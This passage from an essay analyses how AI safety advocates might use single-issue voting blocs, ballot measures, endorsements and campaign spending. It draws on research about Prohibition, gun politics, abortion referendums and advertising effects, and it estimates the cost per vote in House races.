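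Another explanation for the League's success is that it pushed legislators toward what their constituents already wanted. In *Dyadic Representation in the American North and South*, Olson and Snyder (2021) used county returns from Prohibition referendums to estimate opinion in each legislative district, and found that legislators' votes followed it closely in both the North and the South. Where most voters supported Prohibition, the League was hardly imposing a minority's will. Its bloc may have mattered mainly by making legislators pay attention to a majority they could otherwise have ignored, which is closer to what AI safety advocates hope to do.

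The Southern result is puzzling because a bloc gains no leverage by threatening to switch parties where only one party can win. One of the two researchers suggests in Broadstreet's *Prohibition, Parties, and Representation* that the competition came from primaries instead.

The League's power had limits. Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*, drawing on the historian Thomas Pegram, attributes the League's failure in Maryland to open attacks on the Democratic Party, poor relations with local bosses and a large German population. In Minnesota in 1926, the League dropped Representative Oscar Keller after four terms and put up a replacement. Time reported that Melvin Maas, a 28-year-old bond salesman who opposed Prohibition, won more votes than the two of them combined. By then, opponents had built single-issue groups of their own, above all the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, and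 in 1933 they won repeal.

### Abortion and the ballot measure

Repeal campaigners avoided the state legislatures, where the League's bloc had worked so well. At their urging, Congress sent the Twenty-first Amendment to special state conventions. Voters elected the delegates on the single question of ending Prohibition, so people could vote for repeal without abandoning their party or a favorite legislator.

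State ballot measures on abortion have worked the same way since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. That August, 59% of voters in Kansas, a reliably Republican state, rejected an amendment that would have removed protection for abortion from the state constitution. In November 2023, 57% of Ohio voters approved a right to abortion. In November 2024, about 52% of Missouri voters approved one, and nearly 59% voted for Donald Trump. Those shares add up to about 110%, so at least roughly one voter in ten must have voted for both. Arizona and Montana also voted for both Trump and abortion rights that day. Florida voted for Trump too, and 57% of its voters supported abortion rights, but the measure needed 60% to pass.

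As with the data center measures, Missourians could support the policy without giving up their party's candidate. The two committed minorities that cancel each other out in the Senate no longer decided the outcome, because everyone with even a mild opinion could vote on the policy itself. The same thing happened with guns in November 2014, when voters in Washington State approved background checks with 59% of the vote, a year and a half after the Senate rejected them.

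Voters who care intensely about an issue keep some of their advantage in ballot measures. Bouton and colleagues count only 16 states where citizens can put a law directly on the ballot. Doing so takes signatures, lawyers and money, and the people who care most about an issue are the most likely to pay for it and then to vote. Still, the record of abortion and data center measures suggests that a popular position with few single-issue voters does much better when people vote on it directly than when they choose between candidates.

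AI safety advocates cannot use ballot initiatives to change federal law. They could put testing or disclosure rules for AI developers to voters in a state that allows initiatives, and the polling on a crackdown gives them some reason for confidence. But Congress could override the result, and advocates would need influence over its members to prevent that.

### Do AI safety advocates have a bloc?

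The political scientist Kristin Goss called gun control a "missing movement" because most people agreed with it but hardly anyone organized around it. She estimated that all the gun-control groups together had 268,000 members in 2005, equal to about 0.2% of the people who voted for president in 2004. The National Rifle Association had about four million members in 2004, equal to roughly 3% of those voters.

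AI safety advocates are closer to the gun-control side of that comparison, since even on a generous estimate only 0.25% of voters, or 750 in a House district, put catastrophic risk first. If half of them would desert an incumbent over the issue, the incumbent loses 375 votes. If all 375 go to the opponent, the margin shifts by 750 votes, or a quarter of a percentage point. Only three of the 435 House races in 2024 were that close.

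Politicians can't count such voters directly, so they have to infer how intensely people care. In *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), the political scientist Seth Hill proposes that candidates side with intense minorities because they can be surer of winning those votes, and that they recognize intensity by people's willingness to write, call, turn up or give money. In their review of the book, Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) object that candidates often misjudge what voters want, partly because the people who contact them are unrepresentative. They also ask whether anyone can measure intensity well enough to predict when a minority will win, rather than explain it afterwards.

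Both objections matter for AI. If a few hundred constituents call a member's office about AI risk, the member may think they represent a much larger bloc, which would help advocates until an election exposed the error. Large donations are a poorer signal of voter support. The tens of millions that safety groups spent in 2026 show that some wealthy people and AI company employees care a great deal, but are almost no evidence of how many voters do.

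These voters have more influence if they are concentrated in a few districts. A bloc of 0.25% in every district, or roughly 326,000 people nationally, has almost no influence in any of them. But suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of those people were spread evenly across five districts. Each district would have about 6,500 of them, a little over 2% of a general electorate. In a primary with 80,000 voters, they could be 8%, if they all belonged to the right party and turned out. People who worry about advanced AI probably cluster around universities and technology companies, in places such as San Francisco, Boston and New York. Those districts mostly elect Democrats by wide margins, so the bloc would have to influence the primary.

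AI safety advocates come closest to meeting the condition that no committed minority opposes them. It is hard to find voters who would abandon a candidate for supporting safety tests. The closest are probably people whose work depends on building data centers, and testing rules would not affect most of that work. Green voters also faced no single-issue opponents, yet they moved Republican senators by only about two points. The AI industry's strength is money, which can offset a small bloc without changing anyone's mind about AI, because a super PAC can attack a candidate over immigration or prices.

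Advocates have one more reason for hope, which is that C, the cost to politicians in the model of voting against their own view, may be low on AI safety. C is high for most Democrats on guns, but many members of Congress have no settled view on AI safety, and the two parties' positions were close in Newsweek's scores. A member who hardly minds which way to vote needs very little pressure, so a bloc far too small to change a vote on guns could be enough to change one on safety testing. A small amount of pressure from the industry could also be enough.

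## What an endorsement does to votes

Voters who care about AI safety can act on it only if they know which candidate is on their side. Groups tell them through endorsements, ratings and voter guides, which cost little and could also reach the much larger number of people who mildly favor AI safeguards. An endorsement can change a vote only if the voter hears about it, knows what the group wants, wants the same thing, and learns something about the candidate that the party label didn't already reveal. Most voters don't meet all four conditions.

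### Few voters recognize the group

Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 48% of Americans had heard of the National Rifle Association, 36% of the Planned Parenthood Action Fund, 9% of Leading the Future, and 3% of Fairshake. Respondents most often named the oil and gas industry as the biggest spender on the midterms, which was wrong. Public First started later than Leading the Future, so probably even fewer people knew of it.

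Recognizing an interest group's name is also much easier than knowing what the group wants. In *Heuristic Projection* (2023), Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz asked 3,178 Americans to place two interest groups on a scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. The two were chosen at random from the 45 groups with the largest campaign receipts in 2016. About 40% answered "don't know" and another 15% chose the midpoint. Respondents were only about ten percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

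Those who did answer tended to describe the groups' politics as close to their own. Liberals were more likely to describe conservative groups as liberal or moderate than as conservative, and conservatives made the opposite mistake. Broockman and colleagues call this heuristic projection, meaning that people who don't know a group assume it agrees with them.

The little knowledge they found was mainly among politically informed people and about groups with self-explanatory names, like Gun Owners of America. The AI networks chose names such as Public First, Defending Our Values, Leading the Future and American Mission, and few voters could tell from these which side each is on.

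### How voters read ratings

Many groups also publish scorecards. Each group picks a set of votes in Congress and rates each member from 0 to 100 by how often the member voted its way. In theory, a scorecard helps a group's opponents as much as its supporters, because a voter who wants higher taxes can treat a perfect score from an anti-tax group as a warning.

Broockman and colleagues tested this in two national surveys, with 3,958 people in 2018 and 3,892 in 2020. Respondents guessed how their own representative in the House had voted on eight or nine bills, some after seeing a group's real rating of that representative. In the first survey, a randomly chosen three-quarters saw no rating. They guessed right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, probably because they knew the representative's party. Seeing a relevant rating changed accuracy by −0.3 points in the first survey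 and +1.7 points in the second. Almost all of the 1.7-point gain came from the ratings of one group, the Human Rights Campaign, an LGBT organization.

The ratings changed how people felt about their representative. Respondents who saw a positive rating instead of a negative one thought the representative agreed with them on 0.36 more bills. Their support was also 0.15 standard deviations higher, about a seventh of the usual gap between Democrats and Republicans. These effects did not detectably depend on whether respondents agreed with the group. On average, a high score from the anti-tax group Americans for Prosperity would therefore work as a recommendation even for people who want taxes raised.

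The 0.15 figure overstates what an endorsement would do, because it measures the gap between a good rating and a bad one. In the first survey, a good rating raised perceived agreement by 0.16 bills compared with no rating, and a bad rating lowered it by 0.21. If the effect on support splits in the same proportion, a good rating alone raises support by about 0.06 standard deviations. Respondents also answered minutes after seeing the rating, with no rival campaign to contradict it. Broockman and colleagues leave open whether the effect would last through a real election.

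In a related project, the same researchers told some respondents how their representative had voted, and support changed substantially. So voters care about positions, but they can't work them out from a score. An AI safety group would do better to tell voters that a candidate opposed safety testing than that the candidate scored 20 out of 100.

Scorecards may matter more to politicians than to voters, since a group can warn members beforehand that it will count a particular vote. That works only if members disagree. The National Association of Police Organizations gave good ratings to essentially every sitting member, so the ratings didn't distinguish one member from another. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a scorecard based on that vote would also give nearly every senator the same mark.

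Voters who learn what a group stands for may move away from its candidate. In a field experiment that Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny published in 2009, a liberal group contacted voters on behalf of Democrats running for the Pennsylvania legislature. Some Republicans took the endorsement as a reason to vote against the Democrats. This is a smaller risk for AI safety advocates because few voters are committed opponents of safety rules, but a group that voters came to see as working for one party would face the same reaction.

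### Endorsements that moved votes

The NRA is one of the few groups whose position most voters know, so its endorsement should work better than most. *The Impact of Political Interests in the 1994 and 1996 Congressional Elections* (Kenny, McBurnett and Bordua, 2004) modeled the vote in contested House races. In 1994, the endorsement helped Republican challengers, helped Republican incumbents somewhat, and did much less for Democrats. Challengers also gained where more NRA members lived. All these effects shrank in 1996. The paper concluded that the NRA could amplify a swing toward a party but could not hold one back.

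Truthout's *The Myth of NRA Dominance Part II* describes a similar test by Paul Waldman, a journalist critical of the NRA, on House races from 2004 to 2010 that were decided by 20 points or less. Holding campaign spending and the district's partisan lean constant, Republican challengers with the NRA's endorsement did about two points better than similar challengers without it. Republican incumbents, Democratic incumbents and Republicans running for open seats had no measurable gain.

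A two-point gain for one candidate usually means a two-point loss for the other, so it can reverse a margin of up to four points. The NRA endorsed House candidates 1,038 times across the four elections, and only four endorsed challengers won by four points or less. In *The Myth Of NRA Dominance Part III*, Waldman counts nine such wins in 1994. Without those nine seats, Republicans would still have gained 45 and taken control of the House.

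These estimates could be too low or too high. The NRA endorsed at least 90% of Republican incumbents in each of the four elections, which leaves very few unendorsed ones to compare them with. Holding spending constant also excludes any votes an endorsement won by helping a candidate raise money. But the NRA endorsed few challengers and presumably chose promising ones, so part of their two-point gain may come from their own strength as candidates.

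The right-leaning Independence Institute looked at the same two elections as Kenny and colleagues and reached a more favorable estimate. Medill (2013), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reports it as about 3% more of the vote for every 10,000 NRA members in a district. The NRA then claimed 5 million members, or about 11,500 per House district, so its endorsement would be worth more than three points in an average seat. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that most endorsed candidates gained nothing. Districts with many NRA members are also conservative in other ways, which could account for much of the difference.

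Endorsements may also have small effects because voters who care enough about guns to switch candidates already know where the candidates stand. In exit polls from the 1994 governors' races, gun owners voted as a distinct group, especially in close races, but the NRA's endorsement seemed to contribute little to this.

The talk-show host Oprah Winfrey had far more success in the 2008 Democratic presidential primaries. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, Garthwaite and Moore (2013) estimated that her endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million additional votes. They measured her influence in each area by subscriptions to her magazine and sales of the books she recommended. Obama did better, raised more money and drew higher turnout where those were high. The same measures did not predict results in earlier elections, which makes it less likely that these were just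 places that would have liked Obama anyway.

Carroll and Jones reported in *Most Voters Not Moved by Oprah's Endorsement of Obama* that most Americans in a Gallup poll taken during that campaign said endorsements were not important to their vote. Both findings can be true, because around 35 million people voted in the 2008 Democratic primaries. A million votes is about 3% of them, and nearly everyone else could have honestly told Gallup that Winfrey made no difference. Primary voters also couldn't use party labels to choose between the candidates. But Winfrey already had an audience of millions who trusted her judgment, which no AI safety group has.

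Newspaper endorsements show why it matters who endorses a candidate. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight, 2011) used survey interviews from the 2000 and 2004 presidential campaigns to compare readers' voting intentions before and after their newspaper endorsed a candidate. The endorsements changed some readers' intentions, but an endorsement of the Democrat had less influence when it came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one, presumably because readers could have predicted it. An AI safety group that backed only Democrats would have less influence for the same reason.

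### Why win rates mislead

Groups usually advertise the share of their endorsed candidates who won, and rarely their effect on the vote. NRA (2004) announced a 95% success rate in congressional races. Gun-control groups publish similar numbers. Fortune (2018) reported 83% for Everytown for Gun Safety in that year's federal races, and Brady PAC (2025) claimed 100% in Virginia and New Jersey. FiftyPlusOne (2026), which tracks progressive endorsements, reports a much lower overall success rate partway through the 2026 primaries.

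| Endorser | Races | Endorsed candidates who won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA | US House, 2004 | 241 of 251 (96%) | NRA |
| NRA | US Senate, 2004 | 14 of 18 (78%) | NRA |
| Everytown | Federal, 2018 | 83% of 66 | Fortune |
| Brady PAC | Virginia and New Jersey, 2025 | 100% | Brady PAC |
| Progressive groups | Primaries, partway through 2026 | 55% | FiftyPlusOne |
| NRA, challengers only | US House, 2004–2010 | 19 of 56 (34%) | Calculated from Truthout |

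The NRA and Everytown want opposite laws, but each has had a year when more than 80% of its endorsed candidates won, because its preferred party did well that year. The last row is the most informative because the NRA's endorsement measurably helped only challengers, and about two-thirds of the challengers it endorsed lost.

The other NRA endorsements from those years went mostly to candidates who hardly needed them. Incumbents received 86% of them, 62% of the endorsed candidates won by at least 20 points, and 106 ran unopposed. The NRA favors incumbents deliberately. Ballotpedia quotes its "pro-gun incumbent-friendly policy", under which it supports pro-gun incumbents who seek re-election. The policy assures politicians that the NRA will stand by them if they vote its way. Endorsing a safe incumbent can therefore be a sensible way to influence votes in Congress, even if it changes no votes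 in the election. It also wins goodwill from people who will be in office next year, and a long list of winners makes the next endorsement look more valuable.

Leading the Future's record is similar in some ways. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the network spent $1.1 million helping two Georgia Republicans, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, win House primaries in safely Republican seats. The spending may have mattered in the primaries, but if the network also counts the two candidates' wins in November, those wins will be almost no evidence of its influence. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future's general-election spending had gone mostly to safe seats. Fairshake's record of 2024 wins needs the same caution.

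A win rate can also hide a real change. Progressive groups' success rate in 2026 was about the same as in earlier cycles, but many more of their non-incumbent candidates won primaries. A useful record for an AI safety group would list only non-incumbents in competitive contests, with the odds forecasters gave each one before the group got involved.

### Recruiting candidates early

All of these studies compare candidates already on the ballot, so they don't measure what a group does earlier, when people are deciding whether to run.

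Ellen Malcolm founded EMILY's List in 1985 to elect Democratic women who support abortion rights. The name stands for "early money is like yeast", because a modest sum raised early can attract more. Donors and reporters treat early fundraising as a sign that a candidate is serious. The group recruits and trains candidates, recommends them to its members, and passes on the members' checks while the primary field is still forming. In 1986, it supported Barbara Mikulski in a Maryland Senate primary against the sitting governor and another member of Congress, and Mikulski won the nomination and the seat. Opponents of abortion set up the group now called Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America in the early 1990s. It began by backing women who opposed abortion and later backed men too.

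Neither group's list of winners shows how much it achieved, since both choose promising candidates. But early support can determine who runs as well as how many votes they get, and a group knows what its recruits believe. An AI safety group could be much more confident in a recruit who had worked on AI policy for years than in the Texans whom Public First backed with little public record to go on.

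Endorsing early can also scare off rivals, as Donald Trump's endorsements show. His primary endorsements came an average of about seven weeks before the vote in 2018 and about seven months before it in 2026, according to NPR's *How Trump's 'Complete and Total Endorsement' has reshaped the Republican Party* (2026). NPR concluded that the change effectively clears the field. Nearly 75% of the 2026 endorsements went to incumbents, so the win rate exaggerates Trump's effect on contested races, but studies of votes miss the effect of keeping rivals from running.

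Even an early endorsement from Trump does not guarantee a win. Burt Jones had Trump's backing nine months before Georgia's primary for governor but lost the run-off to Rick Jackson, a billionaire. An AI safety group's endorsement alone would not deter rival candidates, but it might if the group also credibly promised several million dollars.

### What an AI safety group's endorsement could add

Politico's poll also tested AI-related backing directly, by asking respondents to choose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies. Respondents were told what each group wanted, so the question skipped the two steps at which most real endorsements fail. The result also doesn't show how much of the gap came from support for safety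 backers and how much from dislike of industry backers. Dislike of industry backers may account for more of it, since 41% of respondents thought special interests had too much political influence and only 12% thought they had too little.

If so, safety advocates may gain more by exposing an opponent's backers than by announcing their own support. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that "a lot of people don't judge it" until they learn where the money comes from. The same tactic could hurt Public First, because an opponent could tell voters that an AI company is one of its nonprofit's largest donors.

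Suppose a group endorses a candidate without a large advertising campaign in the House district from the earlier examples, which has 80,000 primary voters and 300,000 general-election voters. Suppose that 10% of voters hear of the endorsement, half of those learn what the group wants, and two-thirds of the informed voters agree with it. Two-thirds is generous. That share of Americans in Politico's poll wanted either strict AI regulation or broad principles, but many who want only broad principles would not support safety advocates' proposals. Finally, suppose that one in 20 of those who agree switches candidates in a primary, and one in 200 does in a general election, where party decides most votes. This last assumption is the least certain.

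| | Primary | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 80,000 | 300,000 |
| Hear of the endorsement | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Learn what the group wants | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| Agree with the group | 2,667 | 10,000 |
| Switch to its candidate | 133 | 50 |
| Change in the margin | 0.33 points | 0.03 points |

Under these assumptions, the endorsement could decide an extremely close primary but almost no general election. Heuristic projection might add a few votes from people who hear of the endorsement and wrongly guess what the group stands for. In a crowded primary, the margin would change less, because some switchers would come from candidates who were never going to win.

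The estimate is too low for districts with many committed voters, where an endorsement can decide which of two similar candidates those voters support. In New York's 12th District, for example, the public positions of Bores and Lasher gave voters who cared about AI safety little reason to prefer one to the other. A trusted group could have told those voters which candidate would work harder on the issue, if it had a good answer.

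Endorsements on AI safety also have an advantage over endorsements on guns in a general election. Most voters can guess a candidate's view on guns from the party label, but the two parties' members of Congress are close together on AI safety, so voters learn more from an endorsement. To use that advantage, a group has to reach far more than 10% of voters and explain what it wants in the same message. If half the electorate heard the endorsement and everything else stayed the same, the margin would change by about 1.7 points in the primary and 0.17 points in the general election. Reaching that many people takes mailers, canvassers and television time, and the endorsement becomes one line in an advertisement.

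## What campaign money buys

An advertisement's value to a group depends on how many votes it gains and what it costs. Campaign money can gain votes by persuading people to switch candidates or by getting supporters to vote who would otherwise have stayed home. Both effects can be measured in net votes, where one net vote is one vote added to a candidate's lead over the main rival. Turning out a supporter adds one net vote, while persuading a voter to switch from the rival adds two because the rival also loses a vote.

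For persuasion, the arithmetic is:

**net votes = 2 × R × t × p × d**

R is the number of people who see the message, t is the share of them who vote, p is the share of those voters who switch, and d is the share of switches that last until election day. Suppose a $150,000 mail campaign reaches 100,000 people, 60% of them vote, 1% of those voters switch, and half of the switchers change back by election day. Each of the 300 remaining switchers takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the campaign gains 600 net votes at $250 each. Campaigns know R and can estimate t fairly well, so most of the research is about p and d.

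### Persuasion in general elections

The strongest reason for skepticism about campaign spending comes from field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and leaves similar voters alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments with nine of their own. Most tested mail, phone calls or canvassing, and a few tested television or online advertising.

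In the last two months of a general election, campaign contact with voters raised a candidate's vote share by an average of 0.13 points, or about one voter in 800. The true effect could easily be zero, and the most optimistic reading of the evidence is one voter in 175. The average effect in nine new experiments was also about zero. In these experiments, canvassers from the labor group Working America asked voters at their doors which issue mattered most to them, then argued for a candidate on that issue, so the weak results weren't due to people missing the message.

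Contacting voters earlier in the year appeared to work much better, but the gains faded. In one experiment, television advertising raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points when measured immediately, but the effect was −0.2 points when measured later. In another, the effect of mail fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. Kalla and Broockman argue that the effects fade because by election day voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and the party label resolves most of their remaining doubt.

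Campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points on ballot measures, which have no party label. In primaries the average was 4.5 points, but that number is much less reliable because it comes from seven estimates, one of which is a 42-point gain from a candidate knocking on doors. The plausible range for the primary average is −1.4 to 10.4 points. The two most precise estimates were 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for automated calls.

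### Television advertising

Television advertising is too expensive for many field experiments, so *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2021) uses election results instead. The study counts broadcast advertisements in more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018, including 3,859 House races. Its stricter method compares neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. These counties are otherwise similar, but their residents see different numbers of advertisements. A second method follows each county over time.

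| Office | Gain in vote share from a lead of 100 airings | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02 to 0.03 points | $365 |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points | $125 |
| House | 0.08 to 0.09 points | No estimate |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points | No estimate |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points | No estimate |

Advertising works better for lower offices because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 47% of respondents could not place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. Advertisements in September and October affected election results, but summer advertisements did not. Advertising worked by changing people's opinions of candidates and had little or no effect on which party's supporters turned out.

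These results are close in size to Kalla and Broockman's, though they look more favorable. A one-standard-deviation difference in House advertising between neighboring counties, about 175 airings, moves vote share by 0.15 points. Few field experiments are large enough to distinguish an effect that small from zero. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can still matter in a close race.

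### Do averages hide much better advertisements?

In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) used a complete archive from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements, to check whether a group with a good message can do far better than average. The archive held 617 advertisements that 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns tested in 2018 and 2020. More than 500,000 people watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then reported how they expected to vote.

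The average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, with a standard deviation between advertisements of 1.4 points, the corrected figure in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. In 2020 the average effect was 1.2 points in races below the presidency (standard deviation 0.5) and 0.8 points in the presidential race (standard deviation 0.3). An advertisement two standard deviations above average, better than about 97% of the others, is therefore roughly twice as effective as a typical one. That is a large gain for a campaign, but it would only halve the cost of a vote.

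Hewitt and colleagues also could not reliably predict which advertisements would do best. They looked at tone, emotion, the type of messenger, the use of facts and many other features, but almost nothing that worked in one set of races worked in the others, so campaigns have to test their advertisements. In simulations where a net vote costs $200 without testing, testing raised the gain from a $1 million campaign from 5,000 votes to about 6,600, and the gain from a $5 million campaign from 25,000 to about 40,000. The cost per vote fell to about $150 and $125, respectively. These savings assume that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion when they move from a survey to a real campaign, which hardly anyone has tested.

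Better targeting can help too. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 race to find groups of voters who were easier to persuade. In one state, concentrating on those groups produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting. But such groups turned up in only some elections, and the method requires a large, sophisticated organization.

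Published effects may also be too large. Respondents in Swayable's tests answered questions right after watching an advertisement, and Hewitt and colleagues estimate that such effects are about 100 times as large as those in a real campaign. Researchers are also less likely to publish disappointing results. Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five experiments that had found no effect and had not been written up. In experiments that used actual precinct results instead of surveys, the average effect was −0.02 points. The television estimates are harder to dismiss because Sides and colleagues found that future advertising did not predict current results, which it would have done if campaigns advertised where they were already gaining. The evidence on primaries is the most vulnerable to overestimation because the experiments are few and mostly small.

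### Advertising in primaries

The largest recent study of primary advertising, Bird and Peress's *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (2025), combines surveys of more than 800,000 people from 2000 to 2016. Television markets cross state lines, so people in a state whose primary is weeks away often see advertisements aimed at a neighboring state that votes sooner. Candidates were not targeting those viewers, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the advertising from the reasons for buying it.

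Bird and Peress measure advertising in units of 1,000 gross rating points, which means that the average person sees an advertisement ten times. In an evenly matched race between two candidates, that much positive advertising raised a candidate's vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 points, and the same amount of attack advertising raised the attacker's by 0.4 to 4.1. These are large effects, but they are effects on voting intentions, not actual votes. Two general-election studies used for comparison found gains of 1.5 points and 4.2 to 5.8 points from the same amount of advertising. Bird and Peress conclude that advertising is somewhat less effective in primaries, although one might expect the opposite because primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates.

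Attacks can also backfire in a crowded primary. Candidates with little support often gained when a rival attacked them, apparently because the attack made them look like serious contenders. Only candidates who were already polling well lost support. A super PAC that wants to punish a little-known candidate may therefore do better to promote another candidate.

### Why returns diminish

Early spending in a race reaches people who have heard nothing about the candidates, while later spending increasingly reaches the same people again. In a hypothetical primary, 2,000 voters would switch if a message reached them, and every $250,000 reaches half of those who remain. The first $250,000 wins 1,000 voters at $250 each, the second wins 500 at $500 each, and the fourth wins 125 at $2,000 each.

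Returns on campaign spending also diminish for other reasons. Voters become harder to persuade as they learn about the candidates and form opinions. Television stations have a limited number of ad slots, so prices rise when several groups want them. Most importantly, opponents respond with spending of their own. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes, but they measured a candidate's lead in airings. If both sides buy another 1,000 airings, neither gains a lead, so the extra spending cancels out.

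Most voters in Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments had received no other persuasive visit, and the visits still made no difference, so saturation doesn't explain the weak results in general elections.

Tom Smith, a volunteer on Alex Bores's campaign in New York's 12th District, estimated that a $3,500 donation to the candidate was worth about 25 votes on launch day ($140 a vote) but only four shortly before the primary ($875 a vote). Part of the early value came from showing other donors a strong first day, as with EMILY's List, so the estimate doesn't contradict the finding that early persuasion fades. Smith thought returns to canvassing hardly diminished, since volunteers never came close to covering the district's thousand or so blocks. These are a committed supporter's guesses, but the contrast is plausible, because far more people had seen an advertisement than had met a canvasser.

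### Getting supporters to vote

Kalla and Broockman's near-zero result doesn't apply to turnout, and other experiments show that campaigns can raise it. Sides and colleagues judge that television costs about as much per vote as other campaign activities. Smith estimates that a canvasser in New York gained between a tenth and a third of a vote per hour, by both persuading people and reminding them to vote. At $30 an hour, the wage Smith gives for the campaign's best canvassing leaders, that comes to $90 to $300 per vote.

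Turnout work is cheap only if a group knows who its supporters are. If 70% of the people a group brings to the polls support its candidate and 30% support the rival, each extra voter adds 0.4 net votes, so at $100 per extra voter, a net vote costs $250. Unions and churches can use their membership lists to find supporters. AI safety advocates mostly have no such lists, and their few committed voters probably turn out already. They would have to find people who support the candidate for other reasons, as any other campaign group does.

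### The cost of a vote in a House race

These results allow a rough estimate of what a super PAC pays per net vote in a House race. In 2015 and 2016, according to figures that Sides and colleagues cite, campaigns spent about $2.75 billion on 4.25 million television airings, or about $650 each. Prices have risen by more than a third since then. Super PACs also pay more than candidates, because federal law entitles only candidates to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election. If these two factors double the price to $1,300, then 300 airings, or roughly 1,000 gross rating points, cost about $400,000.

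In a general election, a lead of 300 airings raises a House candidate's vote share by about 0.25 points. For primaries, one point is a cautious middle value. It is below Bird and Peress's range for positive ads, near the low end of their range for attack ads, and between the two precise estimates for mail and automated calls. Bird and Peress's ranges describe voting intentions, which may fade. The table uses the same two districts as before, with two candidates in each race.

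| Race and assumed gain in vote share | Net votes for $400,000 | Cost per net vote | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 300,000 voters, 0.25 points | 1,500 | $267 | 0.5 points |
| General, 300,000 voters, 0.125 points | 750 | $533 | 0.25 points |
| Primary, 80,000 voters, 0.25 points | 400 | $1,000 | 0.5 points |
| Primary, 80,000 voters, 1 point | 1,600 | $250 | 2 points |
| Primary, 80,000 voters, 2 points | 3,200 | $125 | 4 points |
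| Primary, 40,000 voters, 1 point | 800 | $500 | 2 points |

Under the middle assumptions, a net vote costs about $250 in either kind of election, but each vote changes the margin more in a primary. In a primary with 80,000 voters, 1,600 net votes change the margin by two points, compared with about half a point in a general election. For television, this advantage would disappear if primary voters were no easier to persuade than general-election voters, because the group pays for the whole audience, including the many viewers who won't vote in that primary.

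Mail is different because a group can limit it to likely voters. If a series of mailers costs $5 per voter and gains 1.4 points in a primary, as in Kalla and Broockman's most precise mail experiment, adding one vote to the candidate's margin costs about $180. The total cost falls with the size of the electorate, so mailing 40,000 voters costs $200,000, compared with $400,000 for 80,000. In a general election, the same mailers would cost about $2,000 per vote of margin if they persuaded one voter in 800, and about $440 if they persuaded one in 175.

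Geography can matter more than any of these numbers. In a small city, most of a station's viewers may live in one House district, but in New York or Los Angeles nearly all of them live in other districts, and the group pays to reach them anyway. Streaming television lets advertisers choose households more precisely. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, reported that streaming on television sets accounted for over 27% of 2026 ad spending on congressional and governors' races by mid-June, compared with 43% for local broadcast television. The estimates from Sides and colleagues cover only broadcast advertising, so nobody knows how well they fit the current mix of advertising.

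The 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa gives a rough comparison. Zach Wahls led the polls by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Josh Turek, who won by about 25. Smith credits the money with shifting the margin by about 75,000 votes, or $130 per net vote, and suggests $200 after allowing for other causes. The shift is evidence that money can move a primary, but there is no comparison group, and the super PAC may have chosen a candidate who was about to rise.

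Gaining a few hundred votes seldom changes who wins. Smith calculates that about 2% of primaries for open House seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer. A group's candidate would be behind in only about half of those, so 100 extra net votes would change the winner in roughly 1% of such primaries. At $250 a vote, those votes would cost $25,000 and raise the candidate's chance of winning by about one percentage point, on average and before returns diminish. In a race with a clear favorite, the same spending would barely change the candidate's chances.

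### Why AI super PACs advertise on other subjects

Most of this research is about candidate advertising in general, and AI super PACs' ads have often covered the same subjects as everyone else's. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that AI-funded groups were running ads that never mentioned AI. One was Leading the Future's ad for Chris Gober in Texas, which called him a "Trump conservative" (KION, carrying a CNN story). In New York, the network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). CNN's David Wright noted that Joe Lonsdale, a founder of the network, also co-founded Palantir.

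These choices make sense for a group that wants a particular candidate to win. Few voters put AI first, and the industry's position is unpopular, so Leading the Future had little to gain from explaining that position. Primary voters can't use party labels to tell candidates apart, so they want to know who is the most loyal Republican or the strongest opponent of Trump. Michigan Public (2026) reported that immigration was one of the main advertising subjects for both parties in 2026 and that most of the advertisements had run during primary season.

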